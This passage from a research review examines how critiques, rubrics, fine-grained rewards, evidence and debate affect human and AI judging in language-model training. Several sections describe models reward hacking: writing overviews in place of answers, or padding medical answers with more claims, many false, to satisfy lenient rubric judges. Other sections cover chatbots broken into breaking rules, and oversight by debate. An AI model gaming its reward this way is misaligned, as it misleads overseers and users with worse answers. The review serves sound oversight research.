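q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the checklist for the Moon answer has two points, that the year is wrong and that "triumph" adds nothing. A critique that mentions only the wrong year scores 2/3. One that objects to "triumph" but calls the year correct scores 1/2, and one that only says the rival answer is more concise scores 0. The AI judge earns this bonus only if its verdict is also correct. But every point counts equally, so a critique that mentions only "triumph" also scores 2/3.

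Li and colleagues trained AI judges on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives their average scores on seven tests of judging.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for correct verdicts and critiques | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Training the smaller model to copy human critiques made it slightly worse, but both models improved when their own critiques were checked against the human ones. The gains carried over to a language model trained with the judge. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the language model followed 84.8% of prompts before this training, 87.1% after training with the full EnGRICH judge, and 83.7% after training with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts.

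### Using a critique to guide a second attempt

Reinforcement learning on math problems often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score 0, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

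*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses machine-written critiques to help a model solve questions it keeps failing. After training with GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. The researchers asked it to revise its failed answers after reading one of three kinds of critique. When told only that its answer was incorrect, the model solved 7.1% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.9%), but a step-by-step critique raised the figure to 55.4%.

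Critique-GRPO builds this into training. The model first writes several answers, each of which receives a score and a critique. If all of the answers are wrong, the model uses the critiques to write revisions. Training then uses the original answers and some of the revisions, comparing each score with the average of them all.

For example, if four answers score 0, adding one correct revision with a score of 1 brings the average to 0.2. The revision is then 0.8 above average and the original answers are 0.2 below it, which gives the model a difference to learn from. For the Moon question, a model told about the date could try again with 1969, and training would make that answer more likely on the first attempt. With scores alone, the model would have to produce 1969 by chance. Across eight reasoning tests, Critique-GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by about 4.5 points more than GRPO did.

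*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of making a model better at its first attempt. One trains the model to produce its successful revisions without seeing the critique. The other trains it to predict the critique of its own answer, such as a comment that the date "1968" is wrong. Qwen3-235B wrote all the critiques, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, learned from them.

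| Test of first attempts | Scores only (GRPO) | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench, creative writing, scored from 1 to 10 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

When the researchers trained the model with GRPO and simply let it read critiques between attempts, it solved 35.2% of the logic puzzles on its first attempt, no more than with scores alone. Replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct also gave worse results than the full text. The full critiques may have helped partly because they contained knowledge from a much stronger model, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of the format.

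*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (May 2026) introduces a newer method that also trains the model to make better use of critiques as it improves. In science and coding, the method beat both score-only training and earlier methods that learn from revisions, but tests in mathematics showed its limits compared with score-only training.

These experiments on second attempts used no human critiques. The mathematics and logic experiments checked the final answer, so a convincing but wrong revision would earn no reward. The creative writing experiments lacked that protection because an AI judge supplied the scores instead of an answer check.

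### How much longer do critiques take?

Scheurer and colleagues timed people on three tasks. Comparing two summaries took 61.5 seconds on average, writing a critique took 182.5 seconds, and writing an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds. In 1,000 hours, people could produce about 58,500 comparisons or 19,700 critiques. By contrast, people in Whitfill and Slocum's study took only 6–10% longer to give dollar amounts than to make choices.

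Writing a critique took only 7% less time than writing a good summary from scratch. This weakens the usual argument that judging is much easier than writing, at least for texts of a few dozen words. The saving should be larger for a long report or a program, where one sentence can point out an error in work that would take hours to write.

The Reddit experiment used 5,000 critiques and 5,000 comparisons, although the critiques took judges three times as long. For a developer on a fixed budget, a fair test would give the comparison-trained model about 15,000 comparisons.

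Extending a small set of critiques to a larger dataset reduces the cost. In *EnGRICH*, results improved as the number of human critiques rose from zero to 12,000, and even the smaller sets helped. But when Wang and colleagues at Alibaba gave the bonus only on pairs with human critiques and rewarded only the verdict on the rest, the AI judge did worse than with no bonus.

### Do critiques resist persuasion?

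A critique can correct a wrong answer even when the judge prefers it. In the earlier example about the seasons, the judge somewhat preferred the polished, wrong explanation but asked why Australia has summer in December. A comparison would reward the wrong explanation. However, a revision that answered the judge's question would have to give the right cause, and training on it could teach the model that cause.

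In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that written feedback can contain information that comparisons miss. They had an AI model insert errors, such as a wrong name or a reversed condition, into good answers and write feedback about each error. They also collected real complaints from users' conversations with chatbots. A large model and a small one then revised the answers with and without the feedback. An AI judge, told what each problem was, checked whether the revision had fixed it.

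Another AI judge compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where the feedback was needed to fix the problem, so the judge should always have preferred the revision that used it.

| Feedback and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
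| Simulated, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real users, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real users, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Training on those comparisons would often have rewarded the answer that still had the problem. The figures for real users are less certain, because people who checked whether a revision had fixed the problem often disagreed with the AI judge. The study also didn't involve training any models on the feedback. Human judges might have done better at the comparisons, although the people in Findeis and colleagues' study chose the more accurate answer in only about 63% of pairs with planted errors.

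Critiques don't protect against errors the judge misses. Suppose the judge of the Moon answer doesn't notice the wrong date and writes, "Good, but it could be more vivid." The model then makes the answer livelier, keeps the year 1968, and trains on a wrong answer that is now more persuasive.

That risk is realistic, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most factual errors in assertive answers even when asked to look for them. In the Reddit experiment, where people had to name the most important fault in each summary, 77% of critiques concerned coverage of the original post and only 16% concerned accuracy. Missing information may have been the more common problem, but a model trained on these critiques learns much more about completeness than about accuracy.

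Critics can also be wrong about the faults they name. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) used GPT-4 to check human critiques automatically and found a precision of just over 80%, which suggests that nearly a fifth of their claims were inaccurate. AI judges rewarded for matching human critiques can also learn the critics' blind spots. If the human critic objects only to the Moon answer's length, an AI judge that objects only to the wrong year gets no bonus.

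### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Even an honest judge may not know what influenced their opinion. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People sometimes don't realise that something influenced them, even when its effect was large.

Choice-blindness experiments show that people can give reasons for choices they never made. In the first one, by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained why. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking why. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, people reported only 13% of the swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that some people cited features found only in the face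 they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that these reasons did not differ significantly from genuine ones in qualities such as certainty, detail and emotion. So a developer probably couldn't filter out invented reasons by how they sound.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the experiment with comparisons of AI answers. Fifty people each faced four swaps, and 39 noticed none. Some people defended the answer they had rejected. Others hadn't noticed the swap but still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something about what they had preferred. Measurements of pupil size also suggest that some people detect swaps without reporting them, so the experiments may overstate how often people miss them.

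This problem is more serious for some critiques than for others. A judge who writes "I prefer this answer because it is more accurate" may be wrong about their own reason, and may have preferred the answer because it was longer. The PRISM participants who judged longer replies to be more factual could have written such a critique sincerely. But if a judge writes "The date in the second sentence is wrong", anyone can check the claim against the answer, whatever made the judge write it. Asking judges to point out specific faults should therefore be safer than asking them to explain their preferences.

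### When a model doesn't follow the critique

A correct critique helps only if the model can act on it. In a simple test by Scheurer and colleagues, models had to remove up to three named words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest version of GPT-3 did this correctly 38.5% of the time, and the smaller versions 1.2% to 8.2% of the time. On the Reddit summaries, the selected revisions addressed the critique's most important point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the critique.

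Newer models have also struggled. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 and found that they did not fully incorporate outside feedback. The study ruled out the models' confidence, the difficulty of the reasoning and familiarity with the data as explanations, but couldn't establish the cause. Sampling answers in different ways brought only modest improvements.

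## Does it help to ask about single claims or criteria?

A judge who gives one verdict on a whole answer has to weigh its faults against its merits, and the verdict records only the result. The judge who compared the two explanations of the seasons had a doubt about the polished one but still preferred it, presumably because its technical terms and friendly opening outweighed the doubt.

If the judge answers separate questions about the cause and the style, a good mark for style no longer hides a bad mark for accuracy. The question about the cause may also prompt the judge to check it. But training needs a single number, so the developer has to combine the marks, and a high mark for style can still make up for an error if style is weighted heavily enough.

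### Deciding what an error costs

Professional translators already had a scheme for marking errors by type and severity, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It came from two European research projects. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard way to turn these marks into a penalty score. A major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to mark gets 25, the maximum. The earlier mistranslation "The worst food in the world are Portuguese", with one major and one minor error, would get 6.

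The same arithmetic works for AI answers. Suppose a judge finds that the polished explanation of the seasons has one major error, because it gives the wrong cause, and that the plain one has three minor faults, because it is short, dry and lacks an example.

| Cost of a major error | Plain answer, three minor faults | Polished answer, one major error | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 5 | Plain |
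| 2 points | 3 | 2 | Polished |

The judge found the same faults in both rows, so the winner changed only because the developer's weights did. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. That is a sensible statistical reason, but it doesn't show that a mistranslation is five times as bad as a clumsy phrase.

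They then had professionals mark errors in news translations by people and machines, and compared the results with ratings from an annual translation competition. One human translation into German, which paraphrased freely, had come last of ten in the competition but came third with MQM, ahead of every machine translation.

For ranking whole systems, expertise seems to have mattered more than marking errors. Other professionals, who rated each passage from 0 to 6, also put every human translation ahead of every machine, but crowd workers using the same scale did not. The two groups of professionals agreed only moderately on single passages, so the choice of format could matter more there. The study ranked existing systems and didn't train any.

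### One rule at a time

DeepMind used narrower questions to train Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) lists 23 short rules for Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A person received one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and said whether the chatbot had done so. One reward model learned to predict these judgements, and another learned from people's choices between possible replies.

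People judging the same conversations agreed more about whether a conversation broke any of a set of specific rules than about whether it broke one general rule against harmful statements (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 against 0.37). A reward model that assessed each rule in turn also detected violations better than one trained only to label conversations "safe" or "unsafe", scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69.

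Translators may show a similar pattern. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of 0.58 and 0.41 for MQM in two language pairs, significantly higher than for plain ratings. The much lower figures from Song and colleagues' three translators came from a different calculation, which reduced every result to a win, a loss or a tie.

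Training Sparrow only on people's choices made its replies more popular but made it break more rules. Adding the rule judgments to the reward reduced the violations, and most people still preferred the trained chatbot to the untrained one. When people tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

Even so, one broken rule counted for little in the total. When Sparrow picked among several candidate replies, it used a score that amounts to

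score = (chance that people prefer the reply to an average one) × (geometric mean of the chances that it follows each rule)

Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of following one of the 23 rules and is certain to follow the rest. The geometric mean of the 23 probabilities is 0.01 to the power 1/23, or about 0.82. An average reply that breaks no rules scores 0.5. The rule-breaking reply scores higher if people would prefer it to an average reply more than about 61% of the time.

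A developer can prevent this with a veto, which gives a reward of zero to any answer that breaks an essential rule. But the whole reward then depends on one judgment, so an answer wrongly flagged as breaking the rule also gets zero.

### Rewarding single sentences

A judgment that a reply breaks a rule gives the training algorithm no information about which words were at fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected that information for a small model that answered questions from Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error.

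During training, each sentence scored +0.5 if the factuality model found no error in it and −0.5 if it did. Each part of a sentence gained or lost 0.3 for relevance, and the whole answer received a score for completeness. Under these weights, a model can still offset the penalty for a false sentence by adding a true one.

For comparison, the same workers chose between whole answers, and the researchers trained another version of the model on those choices. Workers spent about six minutes per question with either format. When workers checked 200 new answers, the model trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on choices. Workers also preferred its answers overall, by 30.5% to 24.5% with the rest tied, even though the other model was trained on this kind of preference.

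One likely reason is that the narrower questions were easier to learn from. The reward model for completeness put 70.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with only 57.2% for the overall preference model. The workers could also consult the passages and a human-written answer, which made errors easier for them to find than for Hosking and colleagues' hurried workers.

A separate test on toxic language isolated the benefit of locating a fault. A program scored either the finished text or each sentence, so differences between judges could not affect the result. The average toxicity score was 0.192 before training. It fell to 0.130 after training with scores for the finished text, and to 0.081 after training with scores for each sentence.

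The weights mattered in this study too, changing the model's answers even when the human judgments stayed the same. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted fell from 86% to 76%. Removing the factuality reward made the model answer more directly, often with invented facts.

### Rubrics that models write and apply

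Sparrow's rules were the same for every conversation, but newer rubrics usually contain different criteria for each prompt. Few developers can pay experts to write thousands of rubrics, so a model often writes them, and a model also applies them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that rubrics can help even when answers are checkable, because in mathematics they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

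Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In the simplest version of the method, an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall is worth 0.9.

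One example concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric has two essential criteria, one of which is the safe dose, as well as three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion would still get 4.3/5.3, or 81% of the reward.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters scored on HealthBench after training with different rewards. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

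| What the AI judge used to give an overall rating | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by people | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the judge something to check the answer against. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. This fits the earlier prediction that a reference would help people who rate single answers. It also suggests that rubrics help mainly by directing the judge's attention, since the judge in these tests still weighed everything internally. HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them, but the rubric method also did better than plain ratings on a multiple-choice science test.

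*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it uses the same AI judge with and without a checklist. A large model read several answers of varying quality to each prompt and wrote a weighted checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It then scored new answers on every item, with help from small programs for items such as "contains the word 'dense'". The researchers used the weighted scores to pick the better answer in each pair and trained a smaller model on the pairs with DPO.

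The smaller model improved on all five tests of instruction following and general chat. Its InFoBench score, for example, rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When the judge gave overall scores without a checklist, the model improved on none of the tests and fell to 76.1 on InFoBench. A leading conventional reward model produced larger gains in general chat but made the model worse on two of the three instruction-following tests. None of these tests separately measures whether the answers were true.

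### Higher scores, worse answers

In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In response, the team added a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly and leave out unnecessary information.

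Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced reward hacking to judges that give credit too easily and rubrics that leave something out. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics. One AI judge gave the rewards, and three stronger judges from different companies checked the results.

When GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, the training score kept rising while the stronger judges' score levelled off. The three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in the medical training and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required claim, or just addressed the right topic. Such a lenient judge might credit the polished explanation of the seasons for explaining how the Earth's orbit affects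 the temperature, even though what it says about this is wrong.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the rate of rejected credits between 15% and 21% in medicine, but it didn't correct flaws in the rubrics. When the three stronger judges used the rubric, they preferred the model trained with this judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

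The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to whether its claims were true or to things it should avoid. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the weights to test this explanation, and they ran each training set-up only once.

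*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical consultations, where the rubric-trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. When judging without a rubric, one AI judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and another in nearly all. AI judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is fairly convincing. But in dialogue and creative writing, both judges preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

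Adding more criteria about what to avoid may not help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain. Newer methods change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights rubrics during training in response to the model's errors.

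Lists written by people have gaps too. When people tried to make the chatbot behind Sparrow say anything harmful, at least 19 of 566 conversations produced harms that none of the specific rules covered. A rule about single replies also can't catch a pattern across many replies. Despite a rule against stereotypes, Sparrow's training raised its score on one test of gender bias from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype.

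### One impression behind every mark

Asking people about each criterion separately doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently. Their general impression can influence their ratings of particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Workers in Hosking and colleagues' study showed this effect when they marked more factual errors in answers whose only fault was being off topic.

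A halo effect can make a sensible weight harmful. Suppose a judge likes the polished but wrong explanation of the seasons and so ticks "correct cause" for it, but not for the plain, correct one. If a developer then raises the weight for correctness from 1 to 5, the reward for the wrong answer increases. Asking about one criterion at a time, or asking a different person about each, should reduce the problem. The first approach raised agreement on overall quality in the RankME study. But people can still miss an error when asked about it directly, as workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did when answers were assertive.

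Another safeguard is to have judges mark the words that are wrong. Freitag and colleagues think that this stopped translators from penalising a translation just for not being literal. But people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In Wu and colleagues' study, two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, although they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore gave rewards by sentence.

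Less careful workers can mark errors that don't exist. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 people to check short AI-written hotel advertisements against longer descriptions of the hotels. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error. A model trained on such marks would learn to avoid true statements that are slow to check.

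### When finer feedback gave a worse reward model

Detailed judgments can also make a reward model less accurate. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found this with AI-generated images. Nine people had rated each of about 5,000 images for how well it suited its prompt and intended use. One reward model learned to predict their average rating directly. Others first predicted narrower qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined these predictions into an overall score.

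The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better. It was also far cheaper, assuming each extra label cost the same as an overall rating. But the detailed labels did help in a second experiment, where the researchers built the overall score from known qualities.

A reward model that must judge by a list of qualities can use only the qualities on that list. If people like an image for its composition but the list covers only brightness, distortion and six other qualities, the model can't take composition into account, while a model that learns from overall ratings may still pick it up. The quality of the labels could also explain the result, because AI models supplied the detailed scores. Collins and colleagues left collecting such scores from people to future work.

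## Does it help judges to see evidence, criticism or opposing arguments?

When judges lack the knowledge to answer even a precise question, developers can change what they see before they answer. For example, someone judging the polished explanation of the seasons could see an almanac entry saying that the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, a machine-written critique of the explanation, or a debate in which one model defends the explanation and another attacks it.

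Evidence, criticism and opposing arguments could each mislead the judge if they are wrong. Evidence such as an almanac entry leaves the judge to draw a conclusion, but a critique supplies one, so a judge who accepts it without checking also accepts the critic's mistakes. Researchers measure this over-reliance by comparing the accuracy of judges who saw the AI assistant's output with that of judges who didn't, in cases where the assistant was wrong.

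### Machine critics

Besides serving as training data, machine critiques can be shown to judges before they give their verdicts. Saunders and colleagues studied this with summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues with code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in this work machine critiques helped people find flaws, but critics could also object to problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Better critics may therefore not make judging easier if the answers improve at the same time.

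### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI assistant's work help judges and which mislead them. It used 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users, which trained fact-checkers had labelled accurate or inaccurate. Crowd workers who could search the web judged the sentences correctly 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdicts were correct 80.6% of the time. An AI judge trained to check facts was correct 87.7% of the time.

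The AI judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority human verdict. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

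Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They collected new judgments from ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The table shows how often individual judges were right on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What judges saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All sentences |
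|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a quote can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused over-reliance when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, though the effect of a verdict alone wasn't statistically significant. Judges over-relied on the AI despite a warning that it could be mistaken, and in a separate test, paying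 a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance.

Showing judges the AI's verdict is hardly ever the best choice, even when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the rates in the table stayed the same but the AI was right 90% of the time. Judges who saw its reasoning and verdicts would be right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for those who saw only search results and quotes. But the developer would do better to skip the judges and accept the AI's verdicts, 90% of which would be right. All three methods are about equally accurate when the AI is right about 75% of the time. Below that level, showing judges only search results and quotes works best, and above it, accepting the AI's verdicts does.

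### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotes with 264 people to collect enough judgments for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two points higher than with unassisted judges.

Practice may explain much of that gain. The unassisted judgments came from the first round, and people could take part again in later rounds. In a later round, when people had more experience, unassisted judges were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, close to the 75.1% for individual judges with quotes. Combining the AI's verdicts with majority votes now gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with quotes. Showing judges everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain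 sentences to 70.0%.

The same objection doesn't apply to the comparison in the table, because its groups worked over the same few days and the researchers had spread earlier participants evenly among them. The comparison is good evidence that quotes help less practised judges, but the study didn't train a model on anyone's judgments.

A follow-up on more varied tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found smaller benefits. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, on subjects including science, long texts and deception. Combining unassisted human verdicts with those of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

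Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They had mostly learned to accept good suggestions rather than reject bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second gain was not statistically significant.

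The researchers also split each question into parts and asked people about the parts where the model's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but made no difference to detecting deception. They suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Judges who look for evidence themselves can still be misled if they have already seen the model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The researchers had told them that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75%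 were correct.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written. The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead to useful research.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Searching for the wording of a wrong answer, for instance, may turn up pages that support some of its claims, which can feel like progress.

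The experiment doesn't fully establish that seeing the answer caused the problem, because online sources on hard questions might lead anyone to the same mistake. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73% of the time. That group is too small to be conclusive, but its results suggest that reading answers that were right three times out of four gave people little advantage.

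AI judges have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a false note from a supposed expert could overturn up to 40% of correct verdicts, even when the judge had gathered decisive evidence itself.

### Arguments for both answers

One remedy for confirmation bias is to make people consider the alternative. In their other study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each and let them consult an OpenAI chatbot before answering. People could request the chatbot's initial answers, which were right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by a language model, one for each possible answer.

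People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time. But those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. They were also less swayed by the chatbot. The odds they gave its answer rose about threefold on average during the conversation, compared with fivefold for the others.

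The researchers hadn't planned to split the results by whether the chatbot was right, so this finding needs confirmation. Also, in 20 of the 72 conversations where people answered correctly despite the chatbot's initial mistake, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the correct answer. Even so, the finding matters for training, because trusting the chatbot when it is wrong would reward a wrong answer.

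Jain and colleagues also tested opposing arguments by giving one group two AI outputs that reached opposite verdicts on each sentence. These judges didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored it.

### Debate and the single advisor

In a full debate, the two sides also answer each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decide which is right, so that people could supervise models that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

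Experiments have often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the advisor the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also from 2024, used AI judges and found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from giving the judge facts they lacked.

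Two newer studies found benefits for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after discussions with a single advisor.

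That single advisor was wrong half the time by design, which made it a weak competitor to debate. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of sessions when the advisor was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges had reacted the same way to an advisor that was right 75% of the time, their overall accuracy would have been about 72%, slightly higher than with debate. A fairer test would let the advisor argue for the answer it considers correct. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public study with human judges and a modern leading model in which any method like debate had beaten that kind of advisor.

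In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the judges in each group started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single advisor, again assigned to either side, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, a much smaller difference than its 16-point gain.

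When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy further. Among AI judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

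### When do opposing arguments favour the truth?

Suppose one model claims that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and its opponent replies that the Earth is closest in January. A judge can check this in an almanac. The first model must then give up its explanation or defend it with another false claim, which the opponent can also attack. Each new false claim gives the judge another chance to catch the error, while the opponent can keep citing facts that are consistent with each other.

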